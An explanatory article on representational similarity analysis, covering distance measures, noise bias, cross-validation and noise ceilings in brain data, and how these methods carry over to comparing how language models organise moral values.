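# What studies of differences between brains teach about comparing the similarity structure of AI models

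## How similarity structure is measured in brains and in AI models

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by examining which things each of them treats as alike. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008, and neuroscientists have since used it to compare brain regions, people, species and computer models of the brain. Researchers now also apply it to pairs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When two such models give much the same answers to moral questions, researchers need another way to tell whether the models organise moral matters differently inside.

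Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found models that agree with people on one kind of judgment but not on a related one. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and wrote versions with more or fewer grammatical errors, or with a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, rated the morality of the actions almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But its ratings of economic value followed the morality of the action (0.73) much more closely than the price of the object (0.24). Morality also influenced its grammar ratings, but not people's. The evidence on grammar is stronger because people rated the grammar, whereas the prices came from shops, and nobody knows how much morality would have influenced people's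 answers to the same odd question about economic value. Still, a questionnaire on morality alone would have shown near-perfect agreement between the model and people.

### RSA step by step

van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide the method into four steps: estimate an activity pattern for each stimulus, compute how different each pair of patterns is, compare the resulting tables between systems, and work out how uncertain the result is.

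A brain scanner records the activity pattern in a region as a list of numbers, one for each voxel (a small cube of tissue). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, averaged the activations over all the words of a sentence to get one pattern per sentence. A stimulus's representation in a region or layer is the pattern it evokes there.

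Suppose two invented systems take in four words. System A has two units and system B has four.

| Stimulus | Pattern in A | Pattern in B |
|---|---|---|
| lying | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| stealing | 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 5 |
| helping | 5, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |
| sharing | 5, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 5 |

Either system's unit values are enough to sort the four actions correctly into good and bad. The good actions are the ones for which A's first unit is above 3, and they are also the ones for which B's second unit is above 2.

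The next step is to calculate the distance between every pair of stimuli. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For lying and helping in B, the differences are 1, 2, 2 and 0, so the squares add up to 9 and the distance is 3. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four stimuli give six.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| lying, stealing | 3 | 4 |
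| lying, helping | 4 | 3 |
| lying, sharing | 5 | 5 |
| stealing, helping | 5 | 5 |
| stealing, sharing | 4 | 3 |
| helping, sharing | 3 | 4 |

Each column, arranged as a square table with the stimuli along both edges, is a dissimilarity matrix. Together, the dissimilarities in it make up the system's similarity structure, or representational geometry. Stealing is closest to lying in A but closest to sharing in B, because B separates acts more by whether they involve property than by whether they are wrong.

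The last calculation is the correlation between the two columns. Both columns average 4. Multiplying the two deviations from 4 in each row gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4, so the correlation is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5.

Researchers vary the ingredients. A popular alternative to Euclidean distance is one minus the correlation between two patterns, which Wu and Khosla used. van den Bosch and colleagues warn that it can make two stimuli look far apart when neither evokes any real response, since two patterns of pure noise do not correlate. For the final comparison, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, because there is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relation between one system's distances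 and another's. (Ranks also give 0.5 in the example.)

*Examining Similarity Structure* (Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell, 2013) describes testing whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and recomputing the correlation each time. Four labels allow only 24 orderings, and half of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more here, so the resemblance between A and B is not statistically significant. Real studies need more stimuli, such as the 92 images in the data that Nili and colleagues used, which yield 4,186 pairwise distances.

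The calculation uses only distances within each system. It never pairs a unit of A with a unit of B, and it couldn't, since B has twice as many. This is a large part of RSA's appeal for brain research. As Shinkareva and colleagues point out, people's brains differ in shape and in the number of voxels, and the method spares researchers from warping them onto a common template. It suits AI models for the same reason, since two models may have layers of different widths, and even when the widths match, unit 12 of one has no particular relation to unit 12 of the other. Overall scale doesn't affect the comparison either. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates this with the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which can be compared even though São Paulo is vastly larger.

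The other main measure in this literature, inter-subject correlation, follows activity over time. Several people hear the same story in the scanner, and the researcher correlates the activity at one spot in one brain with the activity at the same spot in another. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, write the signal of person A at one voxel as

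x_A(t) = α_A c(t) + β_A id_A(t) + ε_A(t)

Here c(t) is the response to the story that everyone shares, id_A(t) is a response that the story evokes only in A, such as a private memory, and ε_A(t) is everything unrelated to the story, such as head motion or stray thoughts. Only c(t) lines up between people, so the correlation rises with its share of the signal. A low score could therefore mean that a person heard the story in their own way or that they weren't listening, which is a problem for studying differences. Inter-subject correlation also requires matching locations, which RSA does not. Two separately trained models have no corresponding locations, so the measure can be applied to them only after reducing each model's response to a text to something comparable, such as one number per word. Inter-subject RSA also uses pairwise scores from brains, to test whether people who are alike in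 some trait have similar responses.

### When a difference in structure is a difference in values

A difference in similarity structure counts here as a value-relevant divergence if it goes with a difference in what the systems judge, prefer or do. Whether the difference between A and B counts depends on which behaviour is examined. They give the same verdicts on the four actions, so it doesn't count if only verdicts are considered. But if they were asked what stealing most resembles and answered according to their distances, A would answer lying and B would answer sharing. And if each were trained to disapprove more strongly of stealing, the disapproval might spread to lying in A and to sharing in B.

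*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on one value also changes its other values. The study took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, and measured how far each copy moved on the others. The more similar two values were in a model's activations before training, the more training on one tended to carry over to the other. The rank correlation between similarity and carry-over was 0.45 for the best activation-based methods and 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions, with a ceiling of about 0.89 for any symmetric measure. Similarity in activations therefore helps predict changes in behaviour that the descriptions don't, though it leaves most of the variation in carry-over unexplained. The similarity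 matrices of the 66 values also correlated at 0.84 on average across models and training methods, so looking for differences between models like these means looking for departures from a largely shared pattern.

Three other things can pass for a value-relevant divergence, or hide one.

**Networks can differ in similarity structure without differing in behaviour.** Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for networks that multiply an input x by one matrix of weights, W₁, and then by another, W₂. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output at W₂W₁x. But the hidden pattern changes from W₁x to QW₁x, and the distances between the patterns for different inputs can be quite different. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant while the network still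 did its task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built nonlinear networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. One way to do this is to add hidden units that don't affect the output.

It is less clear how often ordinary training produces such differences, which don't affect behaviour. Braun and colleagues also proved that the matrix is unique when a network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, and that resistance to noise in the weights favours a similarly constrained solution. Training may well push networks towards such solutions. Neither paper's proofs cover large language models, so for now a structural difference between two models is a reason to look for a behavioural one.

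Two systems can have the same similarity structure and behave differently. If we reverse the rule that reads A's first unit, so that anything above 3 counts as bad, the new system classifies helping as bad and stealing as good, but its dissimilarity matrix is identical to A's. RSA cannot detect which end of an axis a system treats as good, which is a serious limitation for a study of values.

Language models can have similar internal structure even when their answers differ. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models and compared their layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure related to RSA that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of models scored higher on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). Similarity was high in the layers before a model's success or failure became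 detectable (0.875) and low in the layers after (0.274), so comparing only early layers could miss a disagreement that arises later. High CKA is also weak evidence that models have learned similar things, because networks with random weights resembled one another more (0.864) than trained models did (0.612) in the same study.

Models can differ in similarity structure because they differ in ability. A model that has never learned what an Omega watch costs will place it oddly among other objects, whatever the model's values. The models that Usama and Chang compared ranged from 24.5% to 80.1% correct, and gaps of that size probably show up in similarity structure. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that, among models with seven to nine billion parameters (adjustable weights), the internal arrangement of values is closer to the human one in newer models. Falcon-7B scored 0.20 and Qwen3.5-9B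 scored 0.46. Falcon's lower score might reflect stranger values, but a poorer grasp of the concepts seems at least as likely. Model size can also distort the measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), CKA scores between vision and language models rose with model size, but calibrating the scores removed most of that trend.

One remedy is to compare models of equal ability. Another is to show that the ability is present and something else gets in its way, as Cho and colleagues did. They found the direction in Qwen2.5 7B's activations that separates good deeds from bad ones and reversed each sentence's position along it. The correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at best. The model evidently knew more about prices than its ratings let on. (Merely removing the direction did not work reliably, and Cho and colleagues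 are not sure why.)

### What varies in a brain and what varies in a model

Two scans of the same brain give different results. Nastase and colleagues name breathing, head motion and stray thoughts as sources of variation, and a person who hears the same story again has habituated to it and may understand it differently. Some voxels are noisier than others, and the blood response that the scanner measures lags behind neural activity by an amount that varies between regions. Much of the statistics of RSA is meant to deal with this variability, including the noise ceiling, which estimates the best score a perfect model could reach given the noise and variation in the data.

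Most of these measurement problems don't arise with a model. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly and run the same sentence a thousand times without the model adapting to it. They can also copy the model, alter the copy and compare it with the original, which neuroscientists can't do with a patient's brain. Only the developer has this access to a closed model, so Cho and colleagues had to leave closed models out of their analysis of activations.

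But other things vary instead:

- **Prompt wording.** Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas the verdict survived superficial edits but flipped when the story's point of view changed. Different structured ways of asking for the verdict agreed only 67.6% of the time. Even the order of two options can matter, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair both ways round for that reason. The same paper notes that wording and order sway people's moral judgments too.
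- **Sampled output.** Chatbots usually choose each next word with some randomness. Cho and colleagues, like Usama and Chang, always took the likeliest word, which makes answers repeatable but hides how close the runner-up was. Sampling does not touch the activations for a fixed sentence. It matters once a study reads activations from text that the model itself has written.
- **Layer.** In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and economic positions of the sentences was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. A researcher free to pick the layer afterwards could report either.
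- **Choice of stimuli.** Wu and Khosla found an average RSA score of about 0.53 between language models on sentences from the web, but only about 0.10 when they counted just the pairs of sentences that lie closest together. Among sentences that shared one grammatical form the score was 0.33, and among paraphrases it was 0.50. It is hard to guess beforehand where a set of moral sentences would fall.
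- **Seed.** The seed is the random starting point of a training run, and two runs that differ only in seed give two individuals of the same kind. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 runs of small language models and found training highly consistent, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at predictions instead of activations. Runs first grew alike and then drifted apart, and only the larger models came back together.

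Seed is the hardest of these to deal with, because each new seed means training the model again. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes a small-scale method of training ten copies of each kind of model and correlating the dissimilarity matrices of all 45 pairs of copies. The copies form a reference group, a sample that defines normal variation. A large commercial model usually comes as a single run, so a difference between two of them could be between two kinds of model or just between two individual runs.

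Reliability is how well a measurement agrees with a repeat of itself on the same individual. Models can be measured exactly, so the same sentence at the same layer gives the same numbers every time. Reliability across identical repeats is therefore perfect but uninformative. A useful repeat has to change something that should not matter, such as the wording or the order of the options.

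## Mathematics and simulation: biased distances and noise ceilings

When researchers compare similarity structures, noise makes stimuli within one brain look further apart than they are, and makes the structures of two brains look less alike than they are. Neuroscientists have corrections for both effects. A model's activations contain no measurement noise, so whether the corrections are useful for models depends on how they work.

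### Why noise makes stimuli look further apart

*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) treats a measured activity pattern as the true pattern plus noise. The noise includes the scanner's errors and the brain's variation from one presentation of a stimulus to the next.

Take a single channel, such as a voxel, and let δ be the true difference between its responses to two stimuli. Each measurement carries noise with variance s², and averaging n repeats of a stimulus cuts that to s²/n. The measured difference is δ + e − f, where e and f are the noise left in the two averages. Its expected square is

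E(δ + e − f)² = δ² + s²/n + s²/n = δ² + 2s²/n

The cross terms vanish because e and f average zero and are independent of each other. The squared noise stays, since a square can't be negative. Adding up P channels gives

expected squared distance = true squared distance + 2Ps²/n

So two presentations of the same stimulus will appear some distance apart. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derive a more general version. They divide by P, which makes regions of different sizes comparable and leaves a bias of 2s²/n.

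If every stimulus is equally noisy, the bias adds the same amount to every squared distance. This changes neither the order of the distances nor the correlation between two sets of squared distances. If some stimuli are noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose a scanner measures the invented system B, which has four units and in which lying is closer to helping (a squared distance of 9) than to stealing (16). Each measurement of a unit has a noise variance of 4. Lying and stealing get four repeats each, but head motion spoils all but one of the helping trials. A stimulus with four repeats adds 4 × 4/4 = 4 to each of its squared distances, while helping adds 4 × 4/1 = 16. The expected squared distance between lying and helping is then 9 + 4 + 16 = 29, while the one between lying and stealing is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. Lying now seems closer to stealing than to helping, as it is in system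 A, so the noise hides part of a real difference between the two systems.

Noise that two stimuli share has the opposite effect, because it cancels when one pattern is subtracted from the other. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data with no signal, in which the noise of neighbouring stimuli in a fixed sequence was slightly correlated (0.15), and compared how well two hypothetical structures fitted the data. In 76.8% of the simulations, a structure that grouped neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4) fitted better than one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, although the data contained neither structure.

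Noise levels also differ between people. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) warns that this makes it harder to compare distances across individuals. Stimuli will all look further apart in a restless person's data than in a calm person's.

### Cross-validated distances

The bias arises because a squared distance multiplies noise by itself. A cross-validated distance avoids this by splitting the repeats into two halves, A and B, and multiplying the difference between stimuli x and y in one half by the difference in the other:

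d² = Σ (x_A − y_A)(x_B − y_B), summed over channels

In each channel the product is (δ + u)(δ + v), where u and v are the noise in the two halves. Because u and v are independent and each averages zero, uv also averages zero, so the expected value of the full product is δ², without bias. With more than two partitions, researchers average the products of all pairs of different partitions.

A cross-validated distance can be negative, because when two stimuli evoke the same pattern, the estimates must scatter evenly around zero. Replacing the negative values with zeros would bring the bias back. Without that bias, an average distance near zero suggests that the patterns do not differ. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, Tan and Deng (2026) reanalysed EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from adults looking at photographs of Berlin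 streets. The average cross-validated distance between scenes was 0.007 before the picture appeared and 1.62 between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the stimulus marker. In the pure-noise simulation by Diedrichsen and colleagues, cross-validated distances favoured each of the two false structures exactly half the time.

Cross-validation makes the distance estimate less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that when the true distance is zero, the variance of the cross-validated estimate is M/(M − 1) times that of the plain one, where M is the number of partitions, so the variance is twice as large with two partitions but only 11% larger with ten. The difference matters less for large true distances, where most of the variance comes from a term that the two estimates share. A researcher who is sure that all stimuli are equally noisy can reasonably keep plain distances and compare them by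 correlation.

*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that the cross-validated squared distance equals the average distance between the two stimuli across halves of the data, minus the average distance of each stimulus from itself across halves. The subtracted part reflects only noise, since nothing else can separate a stimulus from itself. The paper's improved version also uses the distances between the two stimuli within each half. It was slightly more reliable than the standard formula on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and more accurate in simulations. It assumes that the noise of different stimuli is as independent within a half as between halves, which is usually safe if the stimuli were presented in random order.

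Noise bias is harder to remove from correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two patterns. Noise multiplies the correlation by a factor below one, so subtraction cannot fully correct it. Suppose half the variance in each measured pattern is signal and the true patterns of two stimuli correlate at 0.6, so their true distance is 0.4. Across halves of the data, each stimulus correlates with itself at about 0.5 and with the other at about 0.3. Caplette and Lippé's cross-validated version takes the difference, 0.2. This method correctly gives identical stimuli a distance of zero, but it multiplies all other distances by the data's reliability, so stimuli would look closer together in people with noisier data.

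The choice of distance can change a study's conclusions. Tan and Deng compared the brain's arrangement of the street scenes with seventeen other descriptions of them, most from vision models. When they replaced the cross-validated distance with correlation distance, the new ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the old one, and a different model ranked first. Bias may not fully explain the change, since the two distances also differ in other ways.

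The most reliable distance isn't necessarily the best one. An earlier cross-validated correlation distance looked very reliable, but Caplette and Lippé traced much of this to a rule that set all values above 2 to 2. Any distance that exceeded 2 in both sessions was therefore identical in both. Without the rule, reliability fell sharply.

### How unreliable data make people look different

Cross-validation gets each distance right on average, but any single estimate is still noisy, and that lowers the correlation between two people's dissimilarity matrices. The attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

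observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability here is the share of variance in the measured distances that comes from the true distances. Noise increases the variances in the denominator of a correlation but, on average, does not change the covariance in the numerator.

In a hypothetical study, every patient and every control has the same true similarity structure. The controls lie still, so their matrices have a reliability of 0.8, while the patients fidget, which lowers theirs to 0.4.

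| Comparison | True correlation | Calculation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controls | 1 | √(0.8 × 0.8) | 0.80 |
| A patient and a control | 1 | √(0.4 × 0.8) | 0.57 |
| Two patients | 1 | √(0.4 × 0.4) | 0.40 |

A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might report that patients see the world differently from controls and from one another. Research on autism faces this problem, because some studies have found less reliable brain responses in autistic people.

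Dividing each observed correlation by its square root brings all three back to 1. This requires good estimates of reliability, and with poor ones the result can exceed 1. The estimates must also come from repeated measurements of the same person. If the researcher used the agreement between patients instead, any real differences among the patients would count as noise, and the division would erase them.

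Averaging within each group also helps. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over k people has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability for one person. With 20 people in each group, the average matrix has a reliability of 0.99 for the controls and 0.93 for the patients, and the two averages correlate at 0.96, so the apparent group difference almost disappears. However, averaging also discards information about individuals, and it does not remove a distortion that everyone shares, such as one stimulus having fewer trials in every session.

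Making each person's data more repeatable doesn't necessarily make different people's data agree more. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreliable Influence of Noise Normalization on the Reliability of Neural Dissimilarity*, tested a common preprocessing step that gives less weight to noisy voxels and to noise that voxels share. Of the three datasets they used, the step clearly improved agreement between two halves of the same person's data in one and worsened it in another. It did not raise agreement between people overall in any of the three. Agreement between people matters a good deal for RSA because researchers usually base the noise ceiling on it.

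### The noise ceiling

Suppose a model's dissimilarity matrix correlates at 0.10, on average, with the matrices of the people in a study. That is a poor result if the data are clean, but it may be an excellent one if they are mostly noise. To distinguish these cases, researchers compare the model's score with the noise ceiling, the score the true model would get on the same data. Since nobody knows the true model, Nili and colleagues estimate lower and upper bounds on that score.

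For the upper bound, the researcher puts everyone's matrices on a common scale, averages them, and correlates each person's matrix with that average. For ordinary correlations, no other matrix can have a higher average correlation with these people's matrices. This holds even for the true matrix, because the average includes some of each person's own noise.

For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which keeps the person's own noise out of the average. But an average over a limited number of people is only a noisy estimate of the true structure, so it correlates less with the person's matrix than the true structure would.

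A model that falls short of the ceiling doesn't capture something that people share. If a model reaches a ceiling far below 1, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment, because no one can tell from the data what the model still lacks.

The upper bound can be well above zero even when the data contain no signal. Suppose n people's matrices contain only independent noise with variance 1. Each person contributes 1/n of the average, so their covariance with it is 1/n, and the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives a correlation of 1/√n. For the 61 people in Tan and Deng's main analysis, that is 0.128, which matches the upper bound measured before the picture appeared, when the brain could not have been responding to it. The lower bound in that period was 0.000. With four people, as in the real brain data that Nili and colleagues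 used for their demonstration, pure noise would give an upper bound of 0.5.

Tan and Deng therefore score models against the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which was 0.193 between 150 and 500 milliseconds. The best description, a layer of the vision model DINOv2, reached 0.098, or 51% of that bound. The model that best predicted how people rated the streets for qualities such as safety and beauty (a correlation of 0.87) reached 21%, the lowest of all the image-based descriptions. A system can evidently predict people's judgments well without arranging the scenes as their brains do. But the structure of the people's own ratings reached only 14%, so the early brain response to a street apparently has little to do with whether the viewer likes it, and the model's low score doesn't show that it arranges the scenes by different values from people's.

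A noise ceiling also counts any artefact that all participants share as signal. Every participant saw the Berlin scenes split into the same two blocks. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, the ceiling's lower bound was 0.281, and a matrix that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of that bound. After the correction, the same matrix scored about zero.

### Matching the ceiling to the score

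Some researchers instead compute a ceiling from split-half reliability. They average each half of the repeats separately, correlate the two averages, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for each half holding only half the data. Van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, point out that the result is a bound on explained variance, but can be mistaken for a bound on correlation because it is itself a correlation. Their literature analysis suggests that most users make this mistake.

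The attenuation formula explains the confusion. Two datasets that each have reliability r correlate at √(r × r) = r. A perfect model has no noise, so it correlates with the data at √(1 × r) = √r, which is higher. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the same square root.

If the reliability is 0.49, a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.70, the square root of the reliability. A model that scores 0.42 reaches 60% of that ceiling and explains 36% of the explainable variance. Dividing 0.42 by the reliability instead of the ceiling would wrongly give 86%.

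Correlation and variance can also be confused when the ceiling is correct. *TRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts brain activity during films, and its ceiling includes the square root. The model's average correlation, divided by that ceiling, is 0.54. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of 0.54, about 29%.

The ceiling must also match the data the model is compared with. DINOv2's score of 0.098 in the street study is an average of its correlations with individual people. Its correlation with the group's average matrix was 0.390, four times as high, because averaging removes noise. That average matrix had a reliability of 0.732, so its ceiling is √0.732 ≈ 0.86. DINOv2 reaches 51% of the ceiling for individuals and 46% of the ceiling for the group average, so the two raw scores indicate nearly the same performance.

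Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, asked how close the usual estimates come to the true ceiling. The paper treats models that predict the activity of each voxel or electrode, and it sets RSA aside, so only some of its results carry over. Its starting point is that people's brains respond to a film with the same underlying signals but mix them differently. In one person's voxel, signal k has strength w_k and the noise has variance σ². The true ceilings, for long recordings, are

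for one person: √( Σw_k² / (Σw_k² + σ²) )

for the average of n people: √( Σw̄_k² / (Σw̄_k² + σ̄²/n) )

where the sums run over the signals and a bar marks an average over people. When all the repeats come from one person under constant conditions, the strengths are the same every time, and both formulas reduce to the square root of signal variance over total variance. When the repeats come from different people, the strengths vary, and that throws the estimators off.

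| Estimator | What it computes | Repeats from one person | Repeats from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation | Agreement between the averages of two halves, corrected | Accurate if all repeats are equally noisy | Too low, but less so with more people |
| Across-trial variance | Variance of the average, minus its noise | Accurate | Too low, but less so with more people |
| Leave-one-out correlation | One repeat against the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Too low, however many people |
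| Trial-to-mean correlation | One repeat against an average that includes it | Usually approaches the ceiling from above | Ends up too low |
| Leave-one-out prediction | One repeat against a prediction fitted to the others | Lower bound | Could reach the ceiling, but too low in simulations |

The accuracy in the table is for long recordings. Split-half correlation and across-trial variance can come out too high when the signal is weak and the recording short.

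Leave-one-out correlation corresponds to Nili and colleagues' lower bound, and trial-to-mean correlation corresponds to their upper bound. With enough people, both approach the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine of the angle between one person's signal strengths and the average person's. Suppose a voxel responds only to faces in half of the people and only to voices in the other half. The average person's voxel responds equally to both, so the cosine is 0.71. Even without noise, the estimated ceiling would be 0.71, although a model fitted to each person separately could reach 1.

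In simulations by Maier and colleagues, the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling when there were about eight or more people. They also tested the formulas on real recordings, including scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*. The estimates behaved much as predicted, but nobody knows the true ceiling of a real brain, and for the average response it could lie anywhere between the across-trial estimate and 1. Ceiling estimates that are too low may explain why researchers often report models that score above the ceiling. When only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. For example, a model that scores 0.3 against a lower bound of 0.6 has reached between 30% and 50% of the ceiling.

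The paper notes in passing that RSA avoids the cosine problem. In RSA, a model supplies one matrix for everybody and is not fitted to each person, so its highest possible score is that of the best shared matrix. The bounds of Nili and colleagues bracket that score correctly. But real differences between one person's structure and the average then lower the ceiling exactly as noise would.

### What takes the place of noise in a model

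For a fixed model that reads fixed inputs, s² is zero, so plain distances need no correction and the noise ceiling between two models is 1. Any lower correlation reflects a real difference, though it may be trivial. To set a ceiling that separates trivial differences from interesting ones, the researcher has to choose some variation to treat as noise. The candidates are prompt wording, the seed and disagreement among human raters.

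**Wording.** If a researcher describes each action in n ways and averages the activations, wording inflates the distances between actions by the same formula, 2Ps²/n, where s² is now the variance due to wording. Cross-validation also works here if the two halves use different wordings, but it removes only effects that differ between the halves. If every sentence about stealing mentions a shop and no sentence about lying does, the shop appears in both halves and counts as part of the difference between stealing and lying, like the blocks in the Berlin study.

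Using the same sentence frames for every action is one precaution, because whatever a frame adds to all the actions cancels in the subtraction. But the noise of two actions is then correlated within each half, which violates the assumption behind Caplette and Lippé's improved distance, so the standard cross-validated formula is safer.

The attenuation formula also applies to AI models. If two models have the same underlying structure but reliabilities across wordings of 0.9 and 0.5, their matrices will correlate at 0.67, and the second model will seem to organise morality differently. Dividing the correlation by √(0.9 × 0.5) corrects this. But unlike scanner noise, which doesn't reflect the person being scanned, sensitivity to wording is a property of the model. If a model's arrangement of moral acts shifts with the phrasing, that may matter more than its average arrangement, so the reliabilities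 are also worth reporting separately.

**Seeds.** *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026) uses a ceiling of this sort. It measures the reliability of a single trained network by correlating each network's matrix with the average of the other networks' matrices, and it combines the result with the reliability of the human participants. The same method could show whether two kinds of language model differ by more than two copies of one kind trained from different seeds do. The comparison has to be between single copies on both sides, because an average over nine copies is less noisy than any one of them. The upper bound, which includes each copy in the average it is compared with, can mislead here as it does with people, since ten copies with nothing in common would still give 1/√10, or about 0.32.

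Variation between seeds isn't always noise. If one training run happens to produce a model with an unusual attitude to deception and the developer releases it, users will encounter that attitude. Researchers can use a noise ceiling estimated from several seeds to tell whether a difference is characteristic of a kind of model, but a difference within the ceiling could still matter.

Noise ceilings have been used in studies of attitudes as well as brains. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* (2024) randomly split people who had taken an implicit bias test into halves, 500 times for each year of data. It used the correlation between the halves as the lower bound of the noise ceiling, and the correlation of each half with the full sample as the upper bound. Because the study aimed to predict average bias, it could reasonably treat differences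 between individual respondents as noise.

Human ratings of moral items can supply a ceiling for models in the same way, but there are two problems. The first is that people's data are noisy and a model's are not. Suppose everyone shares one true structure and each person's matrix has a reliability of 0.5. A typical person will correlate with the average of a large group at √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A model whose structure correlates with the true one at only 0.8 will correlate with that average at 0.8, and so appear more typical than most people. Nili and colleagues caution against formal comparisons like this one, between candidates with unequal noise.

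The other problem is disagreement among raters. Suppose raters make no errors, but half have exactly the structure of system A, in which lying is closest to stealing, and half have that of system B, in which lying is closest to helping. The average matrix puts lying at a distance of 3.5 from both stealing and helping. It correlates at 0.87 with every rater, so the ceiling is 0.87. A model with this average structure reaches the ceiling and is usually counted as perfect, although no rater arranges the four actions that way. A model identical to A matches half of the raters perfectly and correlates at 0.5 with the rest, so it averages 0.75 and falls short of the ceiling.

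Researchers can separate disagreement from noise by asking the same people twice. If each person's matrix correlates at 0.9 with its own repeat but at 0.5 with other people's, the attenuation formula puts the true agreement between people at 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Most of the gap between 0.5 and 1 is therefore real disagreement. A noise-free model that shared one person's structure could reach a correlation of √0.9 = 0.95 with that person's matrix. Comparing the model with each person against this ceiling would show whether it resembles a particular group of people or only the average across everyone.

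## Constructed tests: what a high similarity score can hide

Two models can score close to 1 on a similarity measure and still differ on something important, if that thing takes up little of their activity. Researchers can't easily tell how often this happens in large language models, because they have no independent measure of how alike two models are. They therefore build small networks whose computations they know, or generate random data, and see what scores these get.

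### Networks represent some features more strongly than others

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had two outputs, one for an easy feature of the string and one for a hard feature. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining 27 digits were irrelevant. By the end of training, both outputs were perfectly accurate on strings that were not in the training data.

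Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, although each determined exactly one output. When they kept only the two directions along which a network's activity varied most, its output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate, but its output for the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four directions.

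Part of the gap arises because networks learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that a network can represent a complex feature in several ways. It can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate steps produce different activity patterns. Frequency also had an effect, since features present in 10% of the strings explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

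The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. None of these experiments involved moral features, but whether a lie is excusable depends on a combination of facts, much as the hard feature does, so a language model may well represent excusability weakly.

RSA scores between such networks can be misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features sometimes looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which ignores the overall strength of a pattern, gave similar results.

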